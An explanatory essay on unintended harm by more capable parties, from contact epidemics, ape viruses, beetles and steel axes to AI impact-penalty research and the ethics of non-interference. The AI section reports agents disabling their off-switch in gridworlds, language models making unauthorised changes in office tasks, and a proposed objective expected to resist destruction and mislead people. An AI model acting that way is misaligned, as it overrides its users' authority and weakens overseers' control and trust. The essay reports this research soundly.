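The argument depends on what kind of universalist the stronger party is. Baum and colleagues describe societies that try to maximise a total, such as the number of lives, which can rise even when some individuals die. A society that thought it wrong to kill one person to benefit several others would not reason this way, even if it valued everyone equally. Baum and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios and warn that the large number of harmful ones does not make harm likely.

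## How does the more capable party do harm without meaning to?

A more capable party can do serious harm by accident while studying a less capable one, giving it presents or dropping litter. Unintended interference is any change that the more capable party causes in the other's life or surroundings without meaning to. In the best-documented cases, visitors brought diseases, discarded objects misled animals, or useful gifts upset customs that the givers had not noticed.

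### Epidemics after contact

Epidemics among isolated peoples show what a gap in immunity, power or information can do, but they don't show the effects of a gap in intelligence. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics that killed more than 11,000 people in 59 indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008. In a typical epidemic, 32 people out of 180 died within a year. The death rate averaged 25% but ranged from less than 1% to 97%. Measles, influenza and malaria caused about three-quarters of the epidemics.

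Measles lasts in a population only if births keep adding people who have never had it. In 1957 the statistician Maurice Bartlett compared 19 towns in England and Wales and found that measles was always present in cities of more than about 250,000 people. In places with fewer than about 10,000, it appeared only when somebody brought it in, and then it spread quickly and died out. If a village of 180 last had measles sixty years ago, nobody under sixty is immune. When the disease returns, adults and children fall ill together, and there may be no one well enough to find food or look after the babies.

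Outsiders can infect people they never meet, because a disease can pass from one group to the next, but most of the recorded outbreaks stayed within one society. The exception was the Upper Xingu region of Brazil, where ten societies had influenza in 1948 and measles in 1954 and 1965. Outsiders had contacted many groups there within a short time, and several groups had moved closer together inside a new park.

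Some researchers suspect that low genetic diversity makes native Amazonians more vulnerable to these diseases. Walker and colleagues could not test this directly but found that survival improved quickly. In their statistical model, an epidemic at the time of first peaceful contact kills 24% of the population a year in 1963 and about 10% in 2015. Death rates also fell by about 3% for each year after a society's first contact, which would halve them in roughly 22 years. A population's genes hardly change in that time, so immunity and medical care probably explain most of the improvement.

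The four epidemics recorded since 2000 each killed less than 5% of the population. Two of them were hepatitis, probably of a type that kills few people anywhere, so those two are weak evidence of how deadly measles would be today.

The average death rate of 25% is an average across epidemics, not contacts, so a contact after which nobody fell ill would not appear in the data. The risk from a typical contact may therefore have been lower. But Walker and colleagues also had to leave out some deadly contacts for lack of good records, including missionary contacts with the Zuruahã in 1978 and the Zo'é in 1982.

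### Colds among chimpanzees

Researchers who study wild chimpanzees at close range first habituate them, visiting until the animals stop running away. This began in Taï National Park, Côte d'Ivoire, in 1982. In May 1999, according to *An ounce of prevention is better*, all 32 chimpanzees in one habituated community fell ill with symptoms such as coughing and rapid breathing, and six died.

The Max Planck Society's *Great Apes endangered by human viruses* describes how Köndgen and colleagues identified the cause in 2008. They tested tissue from chimpanzees that had died in outbreaks since 1999 and found two human viruses, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) and metapneumovirus. Both usually give people only a cold, though they kill many infants in poorer countries. The strains closely resembled ones then circulating among people as far away as China and Argentina, so the chimpanzees had probably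 caught them from humans recently. In the fatal cases, bacteria had also infected the weakened animals.

*Common cold viruses circulating in children threaten wild chimpanzees* (Weary, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) also lists outbreaks at other sites, including some that killed no apes.

| Place and year | Apes | Virus | Deaths | Share of the group that died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire, 1999 | Chimpanzees | RSV | 6 | 19% |
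| Côte d'Ivoire, 2009 | Chimpanzees | RSV | 6 | 16% |
| Central African Republic, 2009 | Gorillas | RSV | 0 | 0% |
| Uganda, 2013 | Chimpanzees | Rhinovirus C | 5 | 9% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2014 | Bonobos | RSV | 4 | 40% |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2016 | Chimpanzees | Coronavirus OC43 | 0 | 0% |
| Uganda, 2017 | Chimpanzees | Metapneumovirus | 25 | 12% |

The viruses came from people, but it is less clear how much the danger grows with human contact. In *Commentary on "Pandemic Human Viruses Cause Decline of Endangered Great Apes"*, Goldberg (2008) notes that the outbreaks at Taï became more severe as researchers spent more time observing. Yet the Kanyanchu chimpanzees in Kibale National Park, Uganda, remained one of the largest communities on record despite intensive tourism since the early 1990s. Goldberg cannot say whether they were resistant or just lucky.

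The evidence from another community in the same park is also mixed. Emery Thompson, Machanda and colleagues (2018) report in *Risk factors for respiratory illness in a community of wild chimpanzees* that respiratory illness contributed to 17 of 62 deaths at Kanyawara over 31 years, more than any other known cause. But neither crop raiding, which brought the chimpanzees close to people, nor the rate of illness in the nearby village explained when the chimpanzees became ill. Human visitors could still have been the source, because a single infected person could start an outbreak that the chimpanzees then spread among themselves.

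Weary and colleagues tried to find out how the viruses reach the forest. Between May 2019 and August 2021, they took 1,989 nasal swabs from 234 children living near Kibale and 30 adults who worked in the forest. About 26% of the children's swabs and 9% of the adults' tested positive for a respiratory pathogen. Two-thirds of the positive adult swabs came from people without symptoms, compared with 13% of the children's. Weary and colleagues conclude that children infect adults, who carry the viruses to the chimpanzees without knowing it. If they are right, asking people to stay away when they feel ill will not prevent many outbreaks.

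However, nobody observed this happening, and the team found no human respiratory pathogens in the chimpanzees during the study. Rhinovirus was common in adults without symptoms, but metapneumovirus, which caused the deadliest outbreak in the table, did not appear in any adult swab. That may have been chance, since the study included only 30 adults. The chimpanzees showed no respiratory signs between April and December 2020, when Uganda's pandemic restrictions had greatly reduced illness among people. But they had been ill so rarely before then that this could also have been chance. *Simultaneous outbreaks of respiratory disease in wild chimpanzees* notes that researchers have rarely confirmed the same virus in people and apes at the same time.

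The team at Taï began wearing masks, disinfecting their boots and staying at least 20 feet from the chimpanzees, according to Live Science's *Human Viruses Kill Great Apes*. Another human virus still reached the chimpanzees after strict precautions were in place, causing mild illness in about a quarter of them (Patrono, Samuni and colleagues, 2018, *Human coronavirus OC43 outbreak in wild chimpanzees, Côte d'Ivoire, 2016*).

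Köndgen and colleagues found that the researchers' presence also helped the chimpanzees by deterring poachers. Both the research site and a nearby tourist site had many more chimpanzees than expected in places so easy for poachers to reach. The team estimated that this protection outweighed the deaths from disease. This is a strong argument for keeping researchers in the forest, but not for tolerating the infections, since researchers wearing masks would presumably deter poachers just as well. *Outbreaks of human respiratory syncytial virus in wild gorillas*, published in 2026, still calls habituation an essential tool for conservation, even though human viruses can spread among apes without first adapting to them.

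### Beetles on beer bottles

People can also harm animals they never go near. Many animals find food, shelter or mates by following simple rules about how things look. These rules only had to work for the things their ancestors encountered. When people add something new to the environment, a rule can lead an animal to prefer what harms it. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, or an ecological trap if the animal is choosing where to live.

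In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were in Dongara, Western Australia, watching male jewel beetles fly in search of the large, flightless females. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, two males landed on a beer bottle and tried to mate with it, and the entomologists then searched the area and found two more males doing the same with other bottles. In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) suggest that the males responded to the colour of the glass and to its small bumps, which reflected light much as a female's pitted surface does. One of their photographs shows ants attacking a male.

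For most of the species' history, a large, shiny brown object with a dimpled surface was almost certainly a female, so a male that stopped to inspect it more carefully would only have lost time. Preferring the largest and shiniest females did no harm either, because no female was as big as a bottle. Suppose a male has time to land on ten such objects in his life. He can mate ten times if all of them are females, but only about once if people have left nine bottles for every female, or less often if he finds the bottles more attractive.

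Natural selection might eventually favour males that can tell a bottle from a female, but this would take many generations, whereas a brewery can introduce a new bottle in a year. Gwynne and Rentz saw too few beetles to show whether the population suffered. The harm to hatchling sea turtles is clearer. They leave their nests at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea. Lamps behind the beach can draw them inland, where many die of exhaustion or are killed by predators or cars.

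In these cases, unlike in infection, the harm comes partly from the difference in understanding. Measles would be just as dangerous to a highly intelligent person who had lived in isolation. But a person who walked towards the wrong light could notice the mistake and turn round, or ask someone to switch the lamp off. A turtle hatchling can do neither, and it usually has only one chance to reach the sea.

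### Steel axes on Cape York

A gift can disrupt people's lives even if they understand how to use it. The best-known example comes from the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp, who spent 29 months between 1933 and 1935 with the Yir Yoront and neighbouring Aboriginal peoples on the western side of Cape York Peninsula, in northern Australia. His *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians*, first published in 1952, describes what happened after missionaries began handing out steel axes. The missionaries were no more intelligent than the people they gave the axes to, but they controlled the supply of steel and knew little about what stone axes had meant to their owners.

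Only men made and owned stone axes. Women used them every day, mostly to cut firewood, and had to borrow them from their husbands or male relatives. Each loan reminded both people of the man's authority. But the missionaries also gave steel axes to women and young men. Older men who distrusted the mission and kept away from it sometimes had to borrow axes from women or boys.

The new axes also affected trade. The stone for the old axe heads came from quarries hundreds of miles to the south. Yir Yoront men got it from trading partners in exchange for spears tipped with stingray barbs, and much of this trade took place at the large gatherings where people also held initiation ceremonies. A man who could get an axe from the mission needed these partners less and had less reason to look forward to the gatherings.

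Sharp thought the damage extended to religion. Each clan had its own totems, the animals, objects and events that linked it to its land and to the myths about how the world came to be. The stone axe had a place in this system, but people could not agree which clan the steel axe belonged to. In a passage quoted in Taylor's *Goods and Gods*, Sharp wrote that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He predicted that the Yir Yoront would abandon their totemic beliefs and that many would become anxious or apathetic. The essay *The Revolution of the Ax* also describes a "chain reaction" when metal reaches a society that uses stone, but allows that some effects may be fortunate.

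To see what had happened, Taylor did fieldwork at various times between 1968 and 1988 at Edward River, a former mission settlement of about 280 people, some of them from the groups Sharp had studied. He found that adults and children could readily name their main totems, and he matched sacred sites to Sharp's own maps. Women still had to borrow the men's axes. The church records seemed to confirm Sharp's prediction, since by 1967 the church had baptised some 270 people and married almost half of the couples, but Taylor found that few people still went to services.

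People had included the newcomers in their myths. In one story, two brothers set fire to a huge grass hut while everyone else slept inside. In the version Taylor heard, those who jumped out first were not burnt and were white people, while the others became the ancestors of different peoples depending on how badly they were burnt. This part explains in only four sentences where all the races came from, and Taylor thinks someone added it to an older story.

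People didn't need a myth for every new object, since they assumed that Europeans had stories for the things they brought. When drinking caused trouble, people would say they didn't have the story for alcohol and so didn't yet know how to use it.

Taylor thinks Sharp went wrong by generalising from one clan. Sharp had listed more than 220 totems for this clan, which had only about 40 members. If the other 25 clans had as many, there would have been about 5,000 totems, covering practically everything in the Yir Yoront world and leaving no room for anything new. Taylor never managed to collect a list nearly as long from any clan, though he did not try the one Sharp had used. He thinks the anxiety Sharp saw was a temporary worry about how to secure a regular supply of European goods. People solved that problem by inviting the Anglicans to establish a mission.

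This is good evidence that belief did not collapse, and it suggests that men kept at least some of their authority over axes. It is much weaker evidence about trade. The settlement held its last initiation ceremony in 1946, and by 1988 it had serious problems with alcohol, violence and neglect. Taylor does not discuss the origins of these problems. Outsiders may well have contributed to them, but it is hard to blame the axes in particular, because the same people also acquired a mission, a government administration, new houses and a shop within a few decades.

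### What the stronger party could have known

In several of these cases, the stronger party did not realise that something it was doing mattered. Someone trying to list the side effects of a bumpy beer bottle would probably not have thought of beetle courtship. The missionaries on Cape York could more easily have noticed that borrowing an axe mattered, but they would first have had to see the axe as more than a tool.

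Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the epidemics. By the twentieth century, outsiders in the Amazon knew that measles was infectious. Walker and colleagues note that many recent contacts come from loggers, miners and drug traffickers who are not concerned with isolated people's welfare. Goldberg writes that researchers had long suspected they could infect apes before Köndgen and colleagues confirmed it. In these cases, people had some idea of the danger but took too few precautions, or chose precautions that did not work.

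The weaker party often can't warn the stronger one. A chimpanzee can't report that it began coughing after a particular visitor came, and a whale can't tell people whether the recorded calls they play to it are doing harm. Isolated peoples may not know what a virus is, but they can describe who arrived, who fell ill and what they needed. *Measles epidemic ("romé") among the Hitnü (Arauca, Colombia, 1964)*, a recent ethnographic history, stresses the importance of listening to the indigenous people who survived such epidemics. An older Yir Yoront man could presumably have told the missionaries what it meant to borrow an axe from a boy, if they had asked and understood his language.

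Good intentions help only if people also know what to do and keep doing it. Kim Hill, who co-wrote Walker's paper, was present within weeks of several first contacts. The paper describes missionaries who cared well for the Yora of Peru for up to six months. When the missionaries went on leave, dozens of people died within a few weeks. Something similar happened in an Ache community in Paraguay in 1975, after missionaries who had provided care for a year took a holiday.

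Other contacts went much better. When outsiders contacted a band of 25 Northern Ache in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists fed the sick and injected antibiotics when respiratory infections turned into pneumonia. Only one person died from a contact-related disease. A missionary family contacted the 35 Puerto Barra Ache in 1979 and stayed to look after them, and none died. These groups were small and nobody compared them with similar groups that received no care, but the antibiotics and food probably saved lives. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* also argues that contact need not be devastating if a team provides food and treatment for long enough, though it relies partly on the same evidence.

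Contact can also bring lasting benefits, such as vaccines and tools that people welcome, though whether these justify making contact is a separate question. Walker and colleagues report that surviving populations often recover quickly, growing by nearly 4% a year within a decade of contact. At that rate, a population that had lost a quarter of its members would return to its former size in about seven years, but this recovery should not be counted as a benefit of contact. Walker and colleagues conclude that safe contact requires a qualified team prepared to stay for years or even decades.

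## Can an agent limit its effects on those it does not understand?

A list of forbidden harms leaves out whatever its writer did not think of, such as the effect of a beer bottle on beetles. AI safety researchers have therefore looked for a more general rule. An agent that did its task and changed as little else as possible might avoid harming even those whose needs nobody understands. Most proposals use an impact measure, a penalty in the agent's objective for changes it makes beyond its task.

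No agent can literally obey the instruction "Do your task and change nothing else". A robot that crosses a room moves the air and warms the floor slightly, and these changes lead to others. The instruction has to mean that the robot should change nothing else that matters, so somebody has to say what matters. The review *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) calls the idea "elusive" to formalise.

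Some tasks also require damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that breaks a vase because the vase is on its shortest path with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, but only breaking the eggs is necessary for the task.

### A world that looks much the same

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving a powerful AI the objective

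U = u − μR.

Here u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's effect on the world, and μ is the weight on that effect. Because u has an upper limit and R has none, the AI can't make up for an enormous effect by doing its task extremely well.

To measure R, they compare the world in which the AI comes on with one in which it never does. The atoms would differ between these worlds whatever the AI did, so they use a coarser description. It might consist of billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one complete set of values and X is the event that the AI comes on, then

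R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|,

which is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any such set. An AI that seized power would probably disturb many of the variables at once. Accidents that it can't foresee hardly count. If it gives a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast and this happens to decide a close election, its effect was large but not predictable.

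The weight μ is hard to set. People could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that after a million harmless reductions, the next one might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe value, since people would discuss and react to anything the AI did.

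The approach seems best suited to preventing a takeover of the world, which is a very large change. It may fail to protect a much less capable party whose whole world is too small to register. Crushing a nest, for example, has no effect on the air pressure in Dhaka. Another version of R checks whether the AI makes a difference to anything humans might care about, but this protects the nest only if humans care about it.

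### Keeping options open

Krakovna and colleagues measure what the agent could still bring about. They define the reachability of a state as 1 if the agent is already in it, less if getting there would take many steps, and 0 if the agent can never get there. Their penalty, relative reachability, is

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

In this formula, s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state for comparison. R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from s, and the sum covers all N possible states. The penalty d is therefore the average loss of reachability. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus β times d, where β is the weight on the penalty.

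A simpler penalty measures only how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Any irreversible act incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare another ninety-nine. The relative reachability penalty grows with each vase broken. It could also protect a nest that nobody mentioned, because crushing the nest makes every state with the nest intact unreachable. This requires the agent's description of the world to distinguish an intact nest from a crushed one.

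Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, extended the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives the agent a set of extra goals, which it doesn't pursue but has to remain about as able to pursue as before:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|

R<sub>AUP</sub>(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

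Here s is the current state, a is the action the agent is considering and ∅ is doing nothing. Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is how well the agent could do at extra goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. R now stands for the task reward, not reachability, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Scale(s) is the sum of Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅) over all the extra goals, and dividing by it keeps the penalty from depending on the units the designer uses to score those goals.

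Surprisingly, the extra goals can be random. Someone who breaks a factory machine becomes less able to make many different things, so even goals chosen without the machine in mind will often become harder to achieve. In some of the tests, five random goals were enough.

The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Disabling its off-switch makes an agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage the agent from doing this.

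Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. They compared it with a version of relative reachability that used a different baseline from the one Krakovna and colleagues later recommended.

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
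| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The AUP agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its surroundings and looked nine steps ahead. Another version, which learned without a model, disabled the off-switch. An agent dealing with creatures it doesn't understand is unlikely to have a perfect model.

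Researchers then tried larger worlds. SafeLife is a set of randomly generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports that agents trained only for reward performed well but tended to cause large side effects. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), an AUP agent with a single extra goal preserved the level's green cells. This was encouraging for the time, but the side effects were still changes to cells on a grid.

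### Counting what others can attain

Relative reachability and AUP protect the agent's own options. This often helps others as a side effect, but not always. A robot that parks in front of a burrow keeps almost all its options because it can drive away at any time, but the animal inside may starve.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count what others could attain instead. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, its reward for the last step is

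α<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + γα<sub>2</sub> Σ P(V)V(s′).

The agent's own reward is r<sub>1</sub>. V(s′) is how well another party could do from s′ onward if V correctly describes its interests, and P(V) is the probability that it does. γ discounts the future. The "caring coefficients" α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> weight the agent's own reward and other parties' prospects, respectively, so an agent with α<sub>2</sub> = 0 is selfish. In a variant, the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but gains none for leaving them better off.

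In one of their gridworlds, two agents need the same key to enter a factory. A selfish agent keeps the key and scores −24, while the other agent scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by one point and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it when α<sub>2</sub> exceeds 1/90. If α<sub>2</sub> is above 1, the first agent lets the other use the key first.

An invented example shows what such a penalty can and can't do for a party the agent doesn't understand. An agent earns 10 if it crosses a nest and 9 if it takes a detour. The nest's inhabitants have three goals, each scored by how well they can attain it.

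| Inhabitants' goal | After the detour | After the crossing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising young | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Finding food | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Keeping dry | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The average change is (6 + 0 + 3)/3 = 3. This is the averaged form of attainable utility that Krakovna and colleagues use, but with the inhabitants' goals in place of the agent's. With a penalty weight of β, crossing is worth 10 − 3β and the detour is worth 9, so the agent takes the detour once β exceeds one third.

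If the agent's list of goals doesn't include the nest, the penalty is zero. The agent then crosses no matter how heavily the penalty is weighted, so making it more cautious in general doesn't help.

A longer list doesn't necessarily help either. Adding 300 goals that the crossing doesn't affect lowers the average change from 3 to about 0.03, and β then has to exceed about 34 before the agent takes the detour. A designer could give the nest's goals more weight, but would first need to know they existed.

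The example also assumes that the inhabitants' scores and the agent's reward are on the same scale. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different parties may gain rewards on very different scales, but do not address how an agent would obtain a realistic set of other parties' interests. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes an agent that projects some of its own rewards onto others. This could work for two robots that both need to recharge, but a robot would learn little this way about what a beetle needs.

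Even an agent that knows everyone's interests has to decide how to weigh them. In another test by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the shortest way to an exit runs through someone's garden. An agent that cares a little about the owner walks around the garden. One that cares ten times as much gives up 50 points to build a fence, and the fence forces a third agent to take the longer way too.

### How the penalties go wrong

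Several known failures come from the choice of baseline, the state against which an agent's effects are measured. The obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent started, gives the agent a reason to block changes that others make. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with this baseline took it off the belt. An agent with the same baseline that guarded a nest would have a reason to stop the eggs from hatching.

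A second possible baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. This baseline doesn't penalize the agent for changes others make, but the agent may undo its own good effects. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it could fall and break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counted as a deviation. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

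A third baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues prefer, compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, so it has no reason to put it back. The agent also has to predict later effects, because a vase it places on a belt may not break until several steps later.

This baseline still depends on what doing nothing means. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats makes no difference, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

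Penalising gains as well as losses has a drawback too. If the agent drove a snake away from the nest and raised the inhabitants' score for one goal from 4 to 7, it would be penalised for an average change of 1. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties can impede desirable changes, but without them the agent may again have reason to disable its off-switch. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace the main remaining problems to basic design decisions.

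Many small effects can also add up. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) gives the example of warehouse robots that each do little or no harm alone but block a narrow corridor when several move large shelves through it at once. Suppose thirty crossings are enough to make birds abandon a nest, and forty robots cross at the same time. The birds would leave even if any one robot stayed away, so a robot penalized only for the difference its own choice makes would receive no penalty.

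Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, though they call this a patch. It wouldn't help the birds, because a robot that ignored the other robots would calculate that a single crossing was harmless.

### What current AI agents do

Recent tests of language models suggest that side effects remain common even when people have said what an agent may change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven leading models on 201 simulated office tasks. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of runs that achieved the user's goal. Unclear instructions made such changes more likely, but they also occurred in 8.4% of cases with clear instructions. Side effects may be harder to catch when those affected, unlike office workers, cannot notice a change and complain about it.

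The agent in the nest example can go wrong by not knowing about the nest or by giving it too little weight. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests the second possibility by showing a model an animal in its way and the price of avoiding it. Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. The models already had information about the animals in their way, so a more complete list would not have protected those animals.

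A large enough reward can always outweigh a penalty for harm. If crossing the nest earned 20 instead of 10, the agent would take the detour only if β exceeded 11/3. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) instead starts with a constraint on what is acceptable for the affected party, and considers other objectives only within that constraint. No reward could then justify an unacceptable crossing, but the agent would still have to know the nest was there.

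### Preserving another party's power

A different approach is to protect the other party's ability to affect its own future, regardless of what it wants. Researchers often measure this ability as empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. If someone picks one of four moves at random and each leads to a different place, the move carries two bits of information about where they end up. It carries no information if someone else has locked the doors so that every move leads to the same place.

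Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained simulated assistants with different abilities and objectives to help one user while a bystander pursued other goals nearby. Across 400 small generated gridworlds, assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps reduced the bystander's empowerment most often, in 96% of worlds. Assistants with the same abilities that instead maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's least often, in 27% of worlds, so greater power to act was not harmful in itself.

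These figures also depend on a baseline, which for Yang and colleagues was an assistant that acted at random. In some worlds the bystander started trapped behind a box, and the trained assistant left it there. A random assistant would presumably move the box sometimes, so the measure counts some failures to help as harm.

Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Among the 106 worlds where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less, and the assistant had to know what actions the bystander could take, which would be hard to know for a species that people barely understand.

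Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by the goals a person could attain:

I = log<sub>2</sub> Σ C<sub>g</sub><sup>ζ</sup>

C<sub>g</sub> is the person's chance of attaining goal g, reduced for delay, and the sum covers all possible goals. The number ζ is greater than 1, so a few reliable options count for more than many doubtful ones. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of eight goals they choose has three bits of power.

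Heitzig and Potham combine people's power into one total that gives extra weight to those with the least. At one setting of this weighting, if four people can each choose between two goals, taking that choice from one of them lowers the total however much power the other three gain. AUP has no such protection, because it measures only what the agent itself can do.

They expect an AI with this objective to ask for confirmation before irreversible acts and to let people pause it in most cases. They also expect it to resist being destroyed, and perhaps to mislead people about each other when this would help those people reach their goals. The work is so far theoretical, and they call for independent attempts to find its flaws.

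The method has the advantage that nobody needs to discover which goals a party actually has, because every state in the AI's model of the world has to satisfy at least one possible goal. But the AI does need a model of how the party would behave given each possible goal. For a jewel beetle, the model would have to predict that a male looking for a mate may land on a bottle.

Heitzig and Potham designed the objective for humans, and they expect difficulties in deciding who counts as human. Anyone who extended it to other creatures would have to decide which ones to include, and an agent could still cross the nest of a creature they left out.

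## Should a more capable society leave a less capable one alone?

A more capable party that can't predict how its actions will affect a less capable one could keep away. Non-interference is a policy of not altering a less capable party's affairs, even to help it. People defend it with several arguments, which don't all support the same policy.

### Why keep away?

Some of the harm from contact is permanent. Nobody can bring back people who die in an epidemic, or make a society forget that outsiders exist. Because contact can't be undone, and a society that holds back can still make contact later, there is good reason to wait when waiting does little harm. That reason is weak when people are dying of something outsiders could cure, because those deaths are permanent too.

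Outsiders also judge the effects of contact badly. The missionaries on Cape York gave away steel axes without realising what it meant to borrow a stone one. Even Lauriston Sharp, who did realise, wrongly predicted that the people's beliefs would collapse. Outsiders who want land or converts also have a motive for believing that contact will do good. But a doctor may know nothing about a people's religion and still know how to prevent measles, so outsiders' poor judgment is a stronger reason against reorganising a society than against offering it a vaccine.

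Self-rule may be valuable even when a stranger would make better decisions. Most people think an adult is entitled to turn down a good job or marry unwisely. This idea is harder to apply to a whole society, because its rulers may be oppressing members who would welcome outside help.

The astronomer John Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, cites a related claim by Kuiper and Morris that full contact with a superior civilisation would end humanity's own development, because that civilisation could teach us what it knew. Ball would rather do research than be a "perpetual pupil". But professional Go players began to leave known sequences of moves earlier after superhuman programs became available, so people with a superior teacher don't necessarily stop exploring. A teacher with answers in every field might discourage exploration more than a Go program does.

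Better medicine could weaken the argument about permanent harm, and longer study could weaken the one about bad judgement, but neither would affect the argument from self-rule.

### *Star Maker* and the Prime Directive

In Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker* (Distributed Proofreaders Canada e-book, 2020), the most advanced society in the galaxy is the Symbiotics, a partnership between a fish-like species and a spider-like one. They find many inhabited worlds that have not yet built a just and united society, and they stay hidden from them "lest they should lose their independence of mind". They reveal themselves only after a world has solved its main social problems and begun to explore nearby planets. By then its people greet the news with joy, whereas earlier it might have frightened or discouraged them.

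But the Symbiotics don't leave these worlds entirely alone. When one of them reaches a crisis, they secretly use telepathy to help its people think and act with more vigour. The people believe they have saved themselves, which protects their confidence. But the help is still paternalistic, because the Symbiotics act for the people's good without giving them a choice.

When the Symbiotics judge a people incapable of further progress, they preserve it for scientific interest, much as humans preserve wild animals in national parks. They watch its civilisation rise and collapse again and again. Non-interference can therefore mean letting people suffer indefinitely because a stronger party has decided that they can't improve.

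Stapledon also describes worlds that set out to civilise the galaxy by force. Their inhabitants cannot imagine that a less developed culture might suit its own people better. He saw that secret help and conquest can both start from a belief that one knows what is good for others, though his novel is not evidence of how real societies behave.

The best-known rule of non-interference is the Prime Directive in the television series *Star Trek*. In *No Contact*, the writer Kenan Malik quotes a version in which each species' right to its "normal cultural evolution" is sacred. This version forbids Starfleet crews to bring superior knowledge, strength or technology to a society that can't handle them wisely. They may not even tell a people without faster-than-light travel that other inhabited worlds exist. In one mission Malik describes, the crew disguise themselves as locals.

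According to Free Astronomy Magazine (2024), the Prime Directive took its inspiration from Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in a state's domestic affairs. But the Charter's members are legal equals, while the Prime Directive rests partly on the assumption that the societies it protects aren't ready. A famous nineteenth-century defender of non-intervention used a similar assumption to justify conquest.

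### Mill's exception

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill generally opposed sending troops to free a people from its own rulers, because he thought liberty won by foreigners would not last. But he limited the rule to "an equal community of nations, like Christian Europe".

Mill gave his reasons for excluding "barbarians" in a passage that the Latin Library reprints as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*. He argued that international rules depend on each side keeping them, and that barbarians would not because their minds were "not capable of so great an effort". He also thought that foreign rule was likely to benefit them. In his view, independence helped advanced nations to develop but usually held others back, and he asked whether Gaul and Spain would have been better off outside the Roman Empire. He concluded that such peoples had no rights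 as nations, except a right to treatment that would prepare them to become nations as soon as possible. He thought conquerors were still bound by the ordinary moral rules between one person and another.

His claim about their minds was false. The peoples Europeans conquered were as intelligent as their conquerors, and many kept treaties that colonial governments broke. The flaw in his argument about benefit is that the conqueror decides who counts as barbarous and when they are ready. The conqueror can then treat resistance as further evidence that a people isn't ready.

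The exception also applied where Britain had most to gain from breaking the rule. Mill worked until 1858 for the East India Company, which governed much of India. In *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, he wrote that Britain should let its colonies leave if, after a full trial of union, they deliberately chose to. He meant colonies he considered ready for self-government, such as those in North America and Australia, but not India.

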